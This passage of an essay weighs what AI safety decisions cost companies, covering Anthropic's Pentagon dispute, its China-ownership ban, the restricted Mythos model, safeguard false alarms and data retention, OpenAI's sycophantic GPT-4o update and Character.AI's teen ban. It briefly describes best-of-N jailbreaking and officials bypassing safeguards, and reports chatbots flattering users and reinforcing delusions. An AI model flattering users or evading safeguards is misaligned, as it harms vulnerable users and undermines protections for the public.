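Smith said a partner had switched to a rival model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration, eliminating more than $100 million of expected revenue. Smith also said the dispute had disrupted talks with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million in total. One customer had paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company had cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million, citing the situation with the Pentagon. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts.

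Press reports of the deal sizes differ partly because Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, gave different examples from Smith's at a hearing on 10 March. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* reports that he described a financial company that paused talks over a $50 million contract and a drug company that wanted to shorten its contract by ten months. The $50 million could be part of Smith's $180 million. Smith's figures total about $300 million, nearly all of it from revenue Anthropic expected, deals it was negotiating, or deals that customers had paused. Some of those customers may have come back.

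A company seeking an injunction has to show that it faces harm that money can't repair later, so Anthropic's executives had good reason to stress the danger. They were under oath, and Lin noted that the government had not rebutted their forecasts, but a claim that something "could" cost billions is hard to disprove. Anthropic had the opposite incentive when it spoke to customers. Booth reported in *How Anthropic’s AI business risk could become existential* that the company told its commercial customers they were "unaffected". That may have been legally correct even while worried customers were delaying deals.

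Rao's larger figure also assumed that the government's actions would stay in force. Lin's injunction interrupted most of them when it took effect in early April, though the designation under the 2018 law remained. So even if Anthropic lost much less than billions, Rao could still have been right about what would have happened without the injunction.

Some outside predictions were bleaker. In March, insiders told Axios (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026) that a lasting blacklisting would cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in contracts over the coming years. A March commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that the $200 million mattered far less than the ripple effect on cloud providers, consultancies and defence contractors, and that Anthropic might not remain viable in the United States for much longer if they all had to certify that they didn't use its products. They were not all required to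 do so, and nothing that drastic happened.

### New users, and a rival's deal

Consumers reacted quickly. According to Booth, Claude reached the top of Apple's chart of free US apps on 28 February, the day after the government announced its measures. The following week more than a million people signed up each day, O'Brien and Toropin reported, citing the company's figures, and Claude became the top AI app in more than 20 countries.

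Sign-ups are worth much less than sales. A week at that pace would bring in seven million people. The Pentagon contract could have averaged at most $100 million a year. To match that with subscriptions at $20 a month, Anthropic would need about 417,000 of those people, or 6%, to pay for a full year. This assumes that none of them would have subscribed anyway, although Claude was growing fast before the dispute. People who stayed on the free version would have added to Anthropic's computing bill.

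OpenAI's behaviour makes the surge in Claude users harder to interpret. Hours after the government punished Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply ChatGPT for classified military work. It said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but later had to amend the agreement. Sam Altman admitted he shouldn't have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Some of Claude's new users may have been rewarding Anthropic, others punishing OpenAI, and others trying a product that had been in the news all week.

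The refusal may also have won Anthropic some goodwill among AI researchers. Dozens of them from OpenAI and Google wrote to Lin in support of Anthropic, agreeing that existing systems could not reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting. That goodwill could help Anthropic recruit from its competitors, though the letter is not evidence that any of the signatories would change jobs.

For people outside the company, OpenAI's replacement deal with the Pentagon matters more than the app chart. If OpenAI's terms allowed uses that Anthropic's had forbidden, the refusal moved the danger from one supplier to another. If public criticism led OpenAI to tighten its terms, the refusal may have helped to restrain a competitor as well. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in the first version of the deal "safety theater", though he later apologised for the memo's tone.

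### Revenue and valuation after the refusal

Anthropic's revenue rose throughout the period, but the published figures measure different things. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) gives run-rate revenue, citing people familiar with the company. The prospectus gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half. With 144% growth between quarters, that implies about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second.

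| Period | Run-rate revenue | Reported revenue | Reported revenue × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | | |
| Around mid-February 2026 | About $14 billion | | |
| Start of March | $19 billion | | |
| First quarter | | $4.7 billion | $19 billion |
| Second quarter | | $11.6 billion | $46 billion |
| Third quarter | | $17.0 billion | $68 billion |

The distinction caused some confusion in March, because Rao's declaration gave Anthropic's total revenue to date as just over $5 billion while the press was reporting a run-rate near $20 billion. Both figures could be right, since the company's reported revenue for 2023 through 2025 adds up to $5.03 billion and the run-rate only projected its latest sales forward.

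The figures also allow a rough estimate of sales in March, when the government's measures were in force and Lin's injunction had not yet taken effect. If January's sales ran at no more than $14 billion a year and February's at no more than $19 billion, March's must have run at about $24 billion or more for the quarter to reach $4.7 billion. The leaked run-rates may count revenue differently from the accounts, but sales almost certainly kept growing. We can infer little from this about contracts under negotiation, which would have brought in most of their money later.

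Anthropic's run-rate revenue more than doubled between the end of 2025 and the start of March. The refusal came only days before the end of that period, so it can't explain much of the increase. Booth points to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which was among its fastest-growing products and had run-rate revenue in the billions of dollars. Demand for coding tools would probably have kept increasing revenue whether or not Amodei had signed the Pentagon's terms.

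Anthropic was growing so fast that a loss of the size Rao feared could have gone unnoticed. If the dispute cost it $2 billion, split evenly between the second and third quarters, then without the dispute second-quarter revenue would have been about $12.6 billion instead of $11.6 billion, and growth over the first quarter would have been 165% instead of 144%. Nobody had a forecast accurate enough to distinguish the two. The slower growth in the third quarter isn't clear evidence of such a loss either, because customers had other complaints by then.

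Investors' reaction was clearer. Rao had warned that the dispute could make it harder and more expensive to raise money, and that investors and customers might scare each other away. In February investors had valued Anthropic at about $380 billion. On 28 May it announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to the research firm Sacra. Excluding the new money, that valuation was $900 billion, 2.4 times the February figure. After its first day of trading in November, Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion.

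The government's lawyers cited Anthropic's rising valuation as evidence that it didn't need an injunction. Lin replied that the rise reflected the protection she had already given the company. That may explain part of the rise, but investors still provided $65 billion in May, knowing that the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the other designation. The dispute did not cut Anthropic off from capital, though it is unknown whether the company would have raised money on even better terms without it.

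A better test of the designation's effect on sales would compare customers that sell to the Pentagon, which had reason to fear it, with similar companies that sell nothing to the government, which had much less. If both groups' spending on Claude had grown at the same rate before 27 February and the contractors' spending then grew more slowly, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of the lost sales. Rising demand for coding tools would affect both groups and largely cancel out. Anthropic's billing records would contain most of the necessary data.

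### The refused contract and the retaliation

The contract itself was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.5% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue at the start of March. A 0.5% rise in other sales at similar margins would have made up for losing it.

Anthropic may not have lost the whole contract. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, but the government's lawyers later argued to Lin that the company's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. The $200 million was also a ceiling, and Anthropic might never have earned all of it. However, the Pentagon could have become a much larger customer than it was under the first contract. Ramasamy reported that run-rate revenue from public-sector customers had quadrupled between December and January, and he expected the business to reach billions of dollars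 within five years.

The measures against purchases by other customers could have cost Anthropic far more. If Rao's "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, the possible loss in 2026 was at least twenty times the contract's highest average annual value. Some of this damage began before the injunction. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, ended its contract with Anthropic, and that the State Department switched its chatbot from Claude to OpenAI. It also reported Lin's finding that three deals had fallen through.

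The injunction treated these losses differently. Lin (2026) wrote that the injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully moving to other suppliers. Losing a customer is an ordinary cost of refusing its terms, and a lab that makes safety commitments should expect to bear it. Orders to other agencies and threats to private companies are not ordinary consequences of such a refusal.

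It is harder to say how much of that second cost was due to the safety commitment. Lin concluded that Anthropic's position in the contract talks would not by itself have led to the punishment. The military had accepted the same two restrictions for years, given Anthropic a top-secret security clearance and praised Claude. Officials raised the idea of calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk only after the disagreement reached the press. If Lin is right, a quiet refusal might have lost Anthropic little more than the contract, though Claude wouldn't have reached the top of the app chart as a result.

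The government maintained that it would have reached the same view of the risk if Anthropic had kept silent. The order of events gives this some support, because Hegseth issued his ultimatum on 24 February, two days before Amodei publicly refused. In it, Hegseth asked the company to accept his terms, not to stop criticising him. However, Amodei had already published an essay on surveillance and autonomous weapons and discussed them in an interview, so the timing doesn't rule out anger over his public statements.

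Politics may also have worsened the consequences for Anthropic, and a lab with the same red lines but better connections might have suffered much less. If OpenAI really obtained similar protections, the Pentagon was willing to accept limits from a supplier it got on with. Amodei's memo claimed that Anthropic was out of favour because it had not supported Trump and had backed AI regulation. Competitors had certainly worked harder to build ties with Trump. Mark Zuckerberg gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and Meta hired Dina Powell McCormick, a former Trump adviser, to help lead its AI strategy, according to a June article in Fortune (2026). Anthropic had made no similar hire.

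A lab considering a similar refusal now has to allow for the chance of retaliation:

expected cost = value of the contract + chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation

If a lab loses a $100 million contract by refusing a customer, and faces a 10% chance of retaliation that would do $2 billion of damage, its expected cost is $300 million, two thirds of it from the risk of retaliation. These figures are illustrative, but they show how one government's response to Anthropic could discourage other labs from adopting the same restrictions, even if Anthropic itself came through it well.

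The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes this worse for suppliers. Henderson warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable. A usage restriction does little to protect people if nobody enforces it. If the full court leaves the ruling in place, labs may have to choose between selling to the military without meaningful limits and not selling to it at all.

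The government also still wanted Anthropic's products. After the company announced Mythos, its model with advanced hacking abilities, in April, Amodei held talks at the White House that Anthropic described as productive. Journalists soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying the model. Anthropic offered some of this help for free, so it regained access to the government but not necessarily the lost revenue. A lab with a less useful model could not have counted on the same treatment.

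Anthropic told investors in October that the dispute might still be expensive. In its prospectus, Nolan reported, the company warned of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and of customers demanding extra contractual protections before they would buy. It also warned of political backlash against its positions on AI safety. That risk continues after the court case, because a company that keeps taking public positions can offend the current government again or offend a later one.

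## Blocked customers, withheld models and safeguards

The contract that Anthropic refused in February 2026 was worth at most about 0.5% of its run-rate revenue. Nearly six months earlier, the company had turned away a group of customers who probably made up a larger share of its sales. In 2026 it also withheld its most capable model for two months, then attached conditions to the version it sold. No government tried to punish Anthropic for turning away those customers or restricting the model, so the effects of these decisions are closer to what a restriction ordinarily costs a company.

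### Companies controlled from China

Companies based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already had no access to Claude before September 2025, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). But a Chinese company could still buy access through a subsidiary in another country. The Decoder relayed a Financial Times report that Chinese companies were setting up more and more subsidiaries in Singapore to get round controls on American technology.

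In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to organisations whose owners control them from regions where it doesn't sell Claude. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. For example, a Singapore software firm that is 60% owned by a Beijing company can't buy Claude, even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore.

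Anthropic gave two main reasons. Chinese law can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services, even if their managers would prefer not to. Customers could also improve their own AI by training it on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation.

TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reports that Anthropic's ban on China-controlled firms could reduce its revenue by hundreds of millions of dollars. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) attributes the estimate to an Anthropic executive who spoke to the Financial Times. According to Rijo's account of the prospectus, Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $1.38 billion, a rate of about $5.5 billion a year. If the ban cost $200 million a year, Anthropic would have needed nearly 4% more revenue from its other customers to offset the loss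 at similar margins, about seven times the break-even for the Pentagon contract.

A year later, $200 million was 0.3% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which understates the cost of the decision because quarterly revenue had grown about twelvefold by then. If the barred customers' spending had grown at the same rate, the bar would have been costing around $2.5 billion a year. However, the executive had a reason to give a high figure, since a larger sacrifice makes a commitment look more sincere.

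Little public evidence shows where these customers went. OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China, and their absence had encouraged the growth of Chinese models. TRT World described Anthropic as the first major American AI company to publicly block customers because of who owned them, so a Chinese-owned company in Singapore may have been able to switch to another American lab. In that case, a rival gained the sale Anthropic lost, and the customer kept access to a frontier model.

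The ban also served Anthropic's commercial interests. A lab that cared only about money might refuse to serve customers who use its model to build a cheaper competitor, but it would probably have chosen a narrower rule. Anthropic's ownership test also excludes Chinese-owned shops and games studios that have no plans to build an AI model, and turning them away loses revenue without protecting Claude from imitators.

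### Two months without Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better at hacking software than its predecessors. Anthropic limited access to selected organisations, which could use Mythos under a programme called Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in their software before criminals had a similar model. Anthropic offered to pay the first part of the cost.

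In early June the company extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Earlier participants had found more than 10,000 critical vulnerabilities, according to Leodex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. On 9 June, about two months after announcing the preview, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also gave Claude Mythos 5 to the vetted partners who already had the preview.

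Anthropic may not have had enough computing power to sell Mythos widely in April anyway. One expert told Fortune (2026) that he shared the concerns about misuse but thought the company probably lacked the chips to serve the model at scale. Anthropic had implied that Mythos was many times larger and more expensive than Claude Opus, its existing high-end model.

When computing power is scarce, withholding a model costs a lab much less than the sales it would have made, because the lab can use the same machines to sell an older model. Suppose a lab's machines are fully busy, and it earns $50 million a month by running an older model on half of them. If it could earn $60 million by running a new model on that half instead, withholding the new model costs it $10 million a month. If the new model needs so much computing power that the lab would earn only $45 million from it on those machines, the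 lab makes $5 million more a month by withholding it.

Computing power was still scarce months later. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, nearly 30% of its revenue, on short-term computing commitments, which cost significantly more than its long-term deals. It would have had little reason to do that if many of its machines had been idle.

A shortage of computing can't explain what Anthropic did after June, though. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, especially against misuse in hacking and biology. Serving one should take roughly as much computing as serving the other. Yet Anthropic sold Fable to the public and kept Mythos for vetted partners, and it made the same division with later versions. The products differ in what they will help a user do, so concern about misuse better explains why Mythos remained restricted.

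Restricting access to the model also brought Anthropic some commercial benefits. News that a model is too dangerous to sell is powerful advertising, and a subsidised trial is a common way to win large customers. Anthropic had good reason to want both the publicity and the customers, as it confidentially filed for its stock-market listing just over a week before Fable's release. However, it didn't choose when the publicity began, because Fortune revealed the model's existence in March after a data leak.

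*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence on whether the model deserved this caution. It found a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, in the ability to exploit software flaws, which means turning them into working attacks. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. The jump made known flaws more dangerous until someone fixed them. That supports keeping the model away from criminals, but delaying its release protects the public only if software makers use the time to repair their products.

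Software maintainers were slow to fix the flaws that AI had found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. On those figures, maintainers had fixed only about 4% by November. Two months was too short to repair most of the flaws, so after June the public had to rely heavily on Fable's safeguards.

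A longer delay would have given rivals more time to catch up. Anthropic warned that competitors might release similar models within six to twelve months, possibly without comparable safeguards. OpenAI later gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra its "Critical" rating for hacking ability. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Still, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Mythos Preview did in April.

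OpenAI limited one release of Astra and shelved another, but had made GPT-6.2 Astra publicly available by December. OpenAI and Anthropic both ended up selling models that they considered highly capable of hacking, and both relied on safeguards to make this acceptable. A lab loses fewer customers by delaying a release when its main competitor is also delaying, although neither company could count on that in advance.

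### When the filter gets it wrong

Fable's safeguards send some suspicious requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). When the safeguards flag a harmless request by mistake, the customer can therefore still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

Even an accurate filter can flag far more harmless requests than attacks, because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every million requests are attacks, and a filter catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless requests. It will flag 95 attacks and 9,999 harmless requests, so about 99% of the requests it flags are false alarms. If engineers cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, the filter will still flag about 1,000 harmless requests, ten times the number of attacks.

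These errors affect some customers more than others. A security company that tests its clients' networks asks the same questions as an attacker, while a marketing department rarely asks anything that looks like hacking. The customers with the best reason to pay for a model that understands attacks are the most likely to lose access to its full ability. Selling Mythos to vetted security organisations solves part of this problem, but it requires someone to do the vetting. Anthropic's attempt in September to loosen some of the original safeguards suggests that it thought they were blocking too much legitimate work.

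Weak safeguards can cost money too. Within days of Fable's release, the US Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the safeguards, and the order forced Anthropic to shut the models down (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then, Anthropic had lost more than two weeks of sales of its newest models, at least abroad. If better safeguards would have prevented the order, they would have been worth having even if they annoyed a fair number of customers.

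Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have circumvented them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

### Thirty days of records

Some business customers complained about data retention. They had agreements for zero data retention, under which Anthropic kept no record of their prompts or Claude's answers. From 9 June 2026, they had to accept 30 days of retention to use Fable 5 or any other Mythos-class model. They could still use older models without it. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations for safety purposes.

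Anthropic's stated reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Each may look odd but innocent by itself. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also consist of many small tasks that seem harmless separately. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, only a small group of approved reviewers can open a stored conversation, and only if the system flags it for potentially serious harm or the customer asks in writing. The reviewers' tools prevent copying, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

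These limits don't help a customer who can't allow a supplier to keep a copy at all. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) listed businesses with sensitive source code, privileged legal documents, financial information or regulated data among those with the most at stake. A law firm, for instance, may have promised its clients that no outside company will store their files. For such a buyer, the rule meant giving up some protection for its own secrets so that Anthropic could better protect other people from attacks.

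Anthropic changed course on 1 September, twelve weeks after the rule took effect, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it had developed with more than 100 customers and three cloud companies. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* explained that the records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, where automated monitoring for misuse continues. Because Anthropic gave up holding the records but kept the monitoring, the change counts against the suspicion that it had wanted the data for some other purpose, such as training.

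The new system wasn't ready, however. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until it was ready. The announcement also warned that criminals were stealing business customers' login credentials, and that such theft is hard to detect without monitoring. Anthropic was therefore temporarily giving up a protection it considered important, for the kind of customer whose credentials criminals were stealing. It may have judged the eligible customers to be low-risk, but commercial pressure is the most likely reason it didn't make them wait. Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

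Mowshowitz lists the retention issue among the causes of Anthropic's disappointing third quarter and says the company discusses it in its prospectus. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) cites a figure from the filing for revenue lost to price cuts and discounts but gives none for retention, so the issue's effect on revenue has to be estimated from indirect evidence.

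### Why growth slowed in the third quarter

Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.8 billion (144%) in one quarter and by $5.4 billion (47%) in the next. Blodget (2026) estimated in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* that revenue barely rose between July and September.

In the Chinese article *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”* ("Anthropic's results are 'good but not good enough'"), 赵 (Zhao) estimated that the company's revenue grew by only 3.4% a month in August and September, against about 33% a month earlier in the year. The estimate assumes that the company's run-rate revenue of $65 billion at the end of July was that month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which puts July's revenue at about $5.4 billion. Early reports put revenue for the whole quarter at $16.8 billion, which left $11.4 billion for August and September. A looser version of Zhao's calculation produced 6.6%. The prospectus later put the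 quarter's revenue at $16.96 billion, which raises the lower estimate to about 4.3%.

The timing doesn't suggest that safeguards were the main cause of the slowdown. The retention rule took effect on 9 June, and revenue apparently kept growing fast into July. Some customers may have taken weeks to decide against Fable, but the rule applied only to Mythos-class models, so nobody had to stop using older models. The export restrictions don't explain the slowdown either. They ended on the last day of the second quarter, so they would have lowered that quarter's sales and made third-quarter growth look faster.

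Spending may have slowed across the whole market. Ramp, a business payments company, tracks AI spending at more than 85,000 American businesses. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that AI spending by the heaviest spenders in Ramp's data peaked in July. These businesses might have reached their budgets or started using cheaper models for simple work. Zhao also pointed to falling prices, and to Ramp data showing that AI use kept growing while spending was flat or falling. Zhao attributed this to cheap open models, which anyone can download and run.

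Price cuts explain a substantial part of the slowdown in revenue growth. Anthropic told investors that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue grew by $1.4 billion less in the third quarter than in the second, so the cuts account for about two fifths of the difference. Their net effect was probably smaller, since lower prices encourage people to use more.

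Mowshowitz put more weight on the products, naming the unpopular Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and OpenAI's Astra, but did not estimate how much each mattered. OpenAI's figures provide some support for the explanation that Anthropic faced a stronger rival. OpenAI's run-rate of about $50 billion at the end of September was 25% above the $40 billion a year implied by its revenue for the whole quarter, so it was probably growing quickly as the quarter ended. Zhao put Anthropic's run-rate at that point between $69 billion and $74 billion, at most 9% above its average for the quarter. The companies count revenue differently, but that matters less when comparing each company's run-rate with its own average than when comparing their totals. A general pause in spending wouldn't explain why OpenAI kept growing faster than Anthropic.

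Retention could still have noticeably reduced Anthropic's revenue. If 100 customers had each held back $5 million of spending on Fable during the quarter, Anthropic would have lost $500 million, or about 3% of revenue. A loss that serious from a single safeguard would be a good reason to redesign it. But Anthropic would have needed about $11 billion more revenue than it had to grow by 144% again, which is more than twenty times this hypothetical loss.

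Anthropic's billing records could show whether the retention rule reduced sales, as they could for the Pentagon dispute. If it did, spending by organisations with zero-retention agreements should have fallen behind similar customers' spending in June and caught up after 1 September, when Anthropic suspended the rule for eligible organisations.

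## Consumer chatbots: safety changes and user engagement

A safety change that makes a consumer chatbot less absorbing can reduce revenue quickly. Subscriptions last only while people keep coming back, and advertising revenue grows with the time they spend. People who dislike a change open the app less often or move to another, as many did in the week of OpenAI's defence deal. Business customers who disliked Anthropic's data retention rule could negotiate, and within three months Anthropic had suspended it for many of them.

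Safeguards against hacking or weapons mostly protect people other than the user, but with a consumer chatbot the person at risk is often the customer, who may prefer the harmful version. The best-documented example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them even when they are wrong. Companies train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and people often rate agreeable answers highly. Anthropic has this problem as well as OpenAI. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude behaved sycophantically in 25% of the conversations about relationships that the company studied, and 38% of those about spirituality.

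### The update that users preferred

In April 2025 OpenAI was choosing between several updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing how the groups responded. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to flatter people and keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April. Users complained at once, and three days later the company began withdrawing it.

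OpenAI explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its A/B tests had measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It had also started using the thumbs ratings as an extra training signal, which probably made the model more agreeable. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to block future releases over this kind of behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good.

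Withdrawing HH solved only part of the problem, because OpenAI went back to its late-March version, which Sam Altman had also described as too sycophantic. OpenAI chose that version because an older one would have been worse at maths, science and coding. People in distress kept talking to it until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died.

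An A/B test is much better at detecting a gain in engagement than a rare harm. After a safer model came out in August, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. Many of them might have shown such signs without ChatGPT. If a company tested two versions on 40,000 people each, it would usually notice a rise in the share returning daily from 50% to 51%. But at OpenAI's rate, only about 28 people in each group would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If one version raised that number by a fifth, to about 34, the company couldn't distinguish the increase from chance. OpenAI also wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress when it tested HH.

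### What the safer model did to usage

GPT-5, released in August, flattered people less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared it with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users complained that it was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend.

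In October, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's internal chat. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That month, Altman announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Customers could now also choose a "friendly" personality for the chatbot. The personality option lets OpenAI please people who miss the old warmth without making the chatbot warmer for everyone else, but the people most at risk may be among those who choose it.

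These reports are good evidence that OpenAI's managers thought safety changes had reduced engagement, but weaker evidence of how much. varunprajan's *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience* quotes Hill's summary of the trade-off, "less usage", which gives no figure. ChatGPT's total audience was still growing. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put it at 500 million weekly users in late April, and it had reached 800 million by the time of the Times investigation.

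Traffic to ChatGPT's website peaked in October, two months after GPT-5 came out, then fell for two months. Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT's traffic fell 5.6% in December while traffic to Google's Gemini rose 28%. Gemini's improvement fits this timing better than GPT-5's colder tone, which should have reduced traffic sooner if it were the main cause. A less engaging ChatGPT may still have made it easier for people to switch.

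### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI is not a frontier lab, but its bankruptcy has put much more detail on record about a consumer chatbot's finances. Its users talk to AI characters, many modelled on celebrities or fictional heroes, and some users treat them as friends or romantic partners. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who had formed a romantic attachment to one of these characters, died by suicide in 2024. His mother sued, and other families later sued over deaths and self-harm. Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI settled several of these cases in January 2026.

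On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) linked the decision to the lawsuits and to pressure from regulators. In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, Matthew Bergman, one of the families' lawyers, said he had never seen a company take responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation. The Kentucky Attorney General pointed out in a complaint against the company that minors could still use other features, including interactive stories.

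The available figures for the company before and after the ban are:

| Monthly figure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Website visits | 182 million (June to October 2025) | 193 million (December 2025 and January 2026) |
| Users | About 20 million (late 2025) | About 12 million (declared in October 2026) |
| Revenue | About $2.5 million (July 2025) | $5.3 million (August 2026) |
| Computing costs | $10 million (average for 2025) | $7 million (average for January to August 2026) |

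The visit figures are averages of Similarweb estimates that DemandSage published. Character.AI's own count, reported in eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, put under-18s at about 10% of users. Visits rose by 6%, whereas they should have fallen by about a tenth if all those users had left and nothing else had changed. Some teenagers presumably stayed for the stories or got past the age checks, and school holidays may have brought in others. The figures don't measure time spent, and they leave out the mobile app.

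Colin Adams, Character.ai's chief executive during the bankruptcy, said in a sworn declaration that it had 12 million users and that active users averaged 120 minutes a day. But Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, notes that Adams didn't specify whether these figures came from before or after the ban. If the number of users did fall from 20 million to 12 million, the loss of every minor would explain only a quarter of the drop. The age checks might have driven away some adults too, but the number of users had already peaked at 28 million in mid-2024, more than a year before the ban.

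### Why the company failed

The ban may even have saved money in the short run, because every conversation uses computing power. In late 2025 Character.AI expected its revenue to reach $50 million a year, or about $4.2 million a month. If minors accounted for 10% of both revenue and computing, removing all of them would have cut monthly revenue by about $0.4 million and monthly computing costs by up to $1 million. The real saving was probably smaller, since some computing costs don't fall when people chat less. The company could also have lost future growth. Still, revenue in August 2026, nine months after the ban, was about twice its July 2025 level.

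Character.AI's finances had been poor for years. It spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, according to figures from Adams's declaration in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), but its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and would have needed about 2.6 times as much revenue to break even. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reported that the company was already considering a sale in August 2025, two months before it announced the ban.

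Competition made it hard for Character.AI to charge more. As Sacra's *Incumbents Bundle Character Chat* explains, Google, Meta and OpenAI can offer similar characters at a loss to keep people using their other products. Character.AI had only one product, priced at about $10 a month, and heavy users could cost it more than they paid.

The legal trouble hurt Character.AI partly by deterring investors. The company blamed "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" as well as its high costs, and Rijo reports that lawsuits and regulators had scared investors away. In the summer of 2025, Character.AI had hoped to raise a few hundred million dollars. At its August 2026 rate of losses, $300 million would have lasted about three years. The lawsuits may therefore have brought the bankruptcy forward considerably, even though they did not make the business unprofitable. The company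 told the court that its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*).

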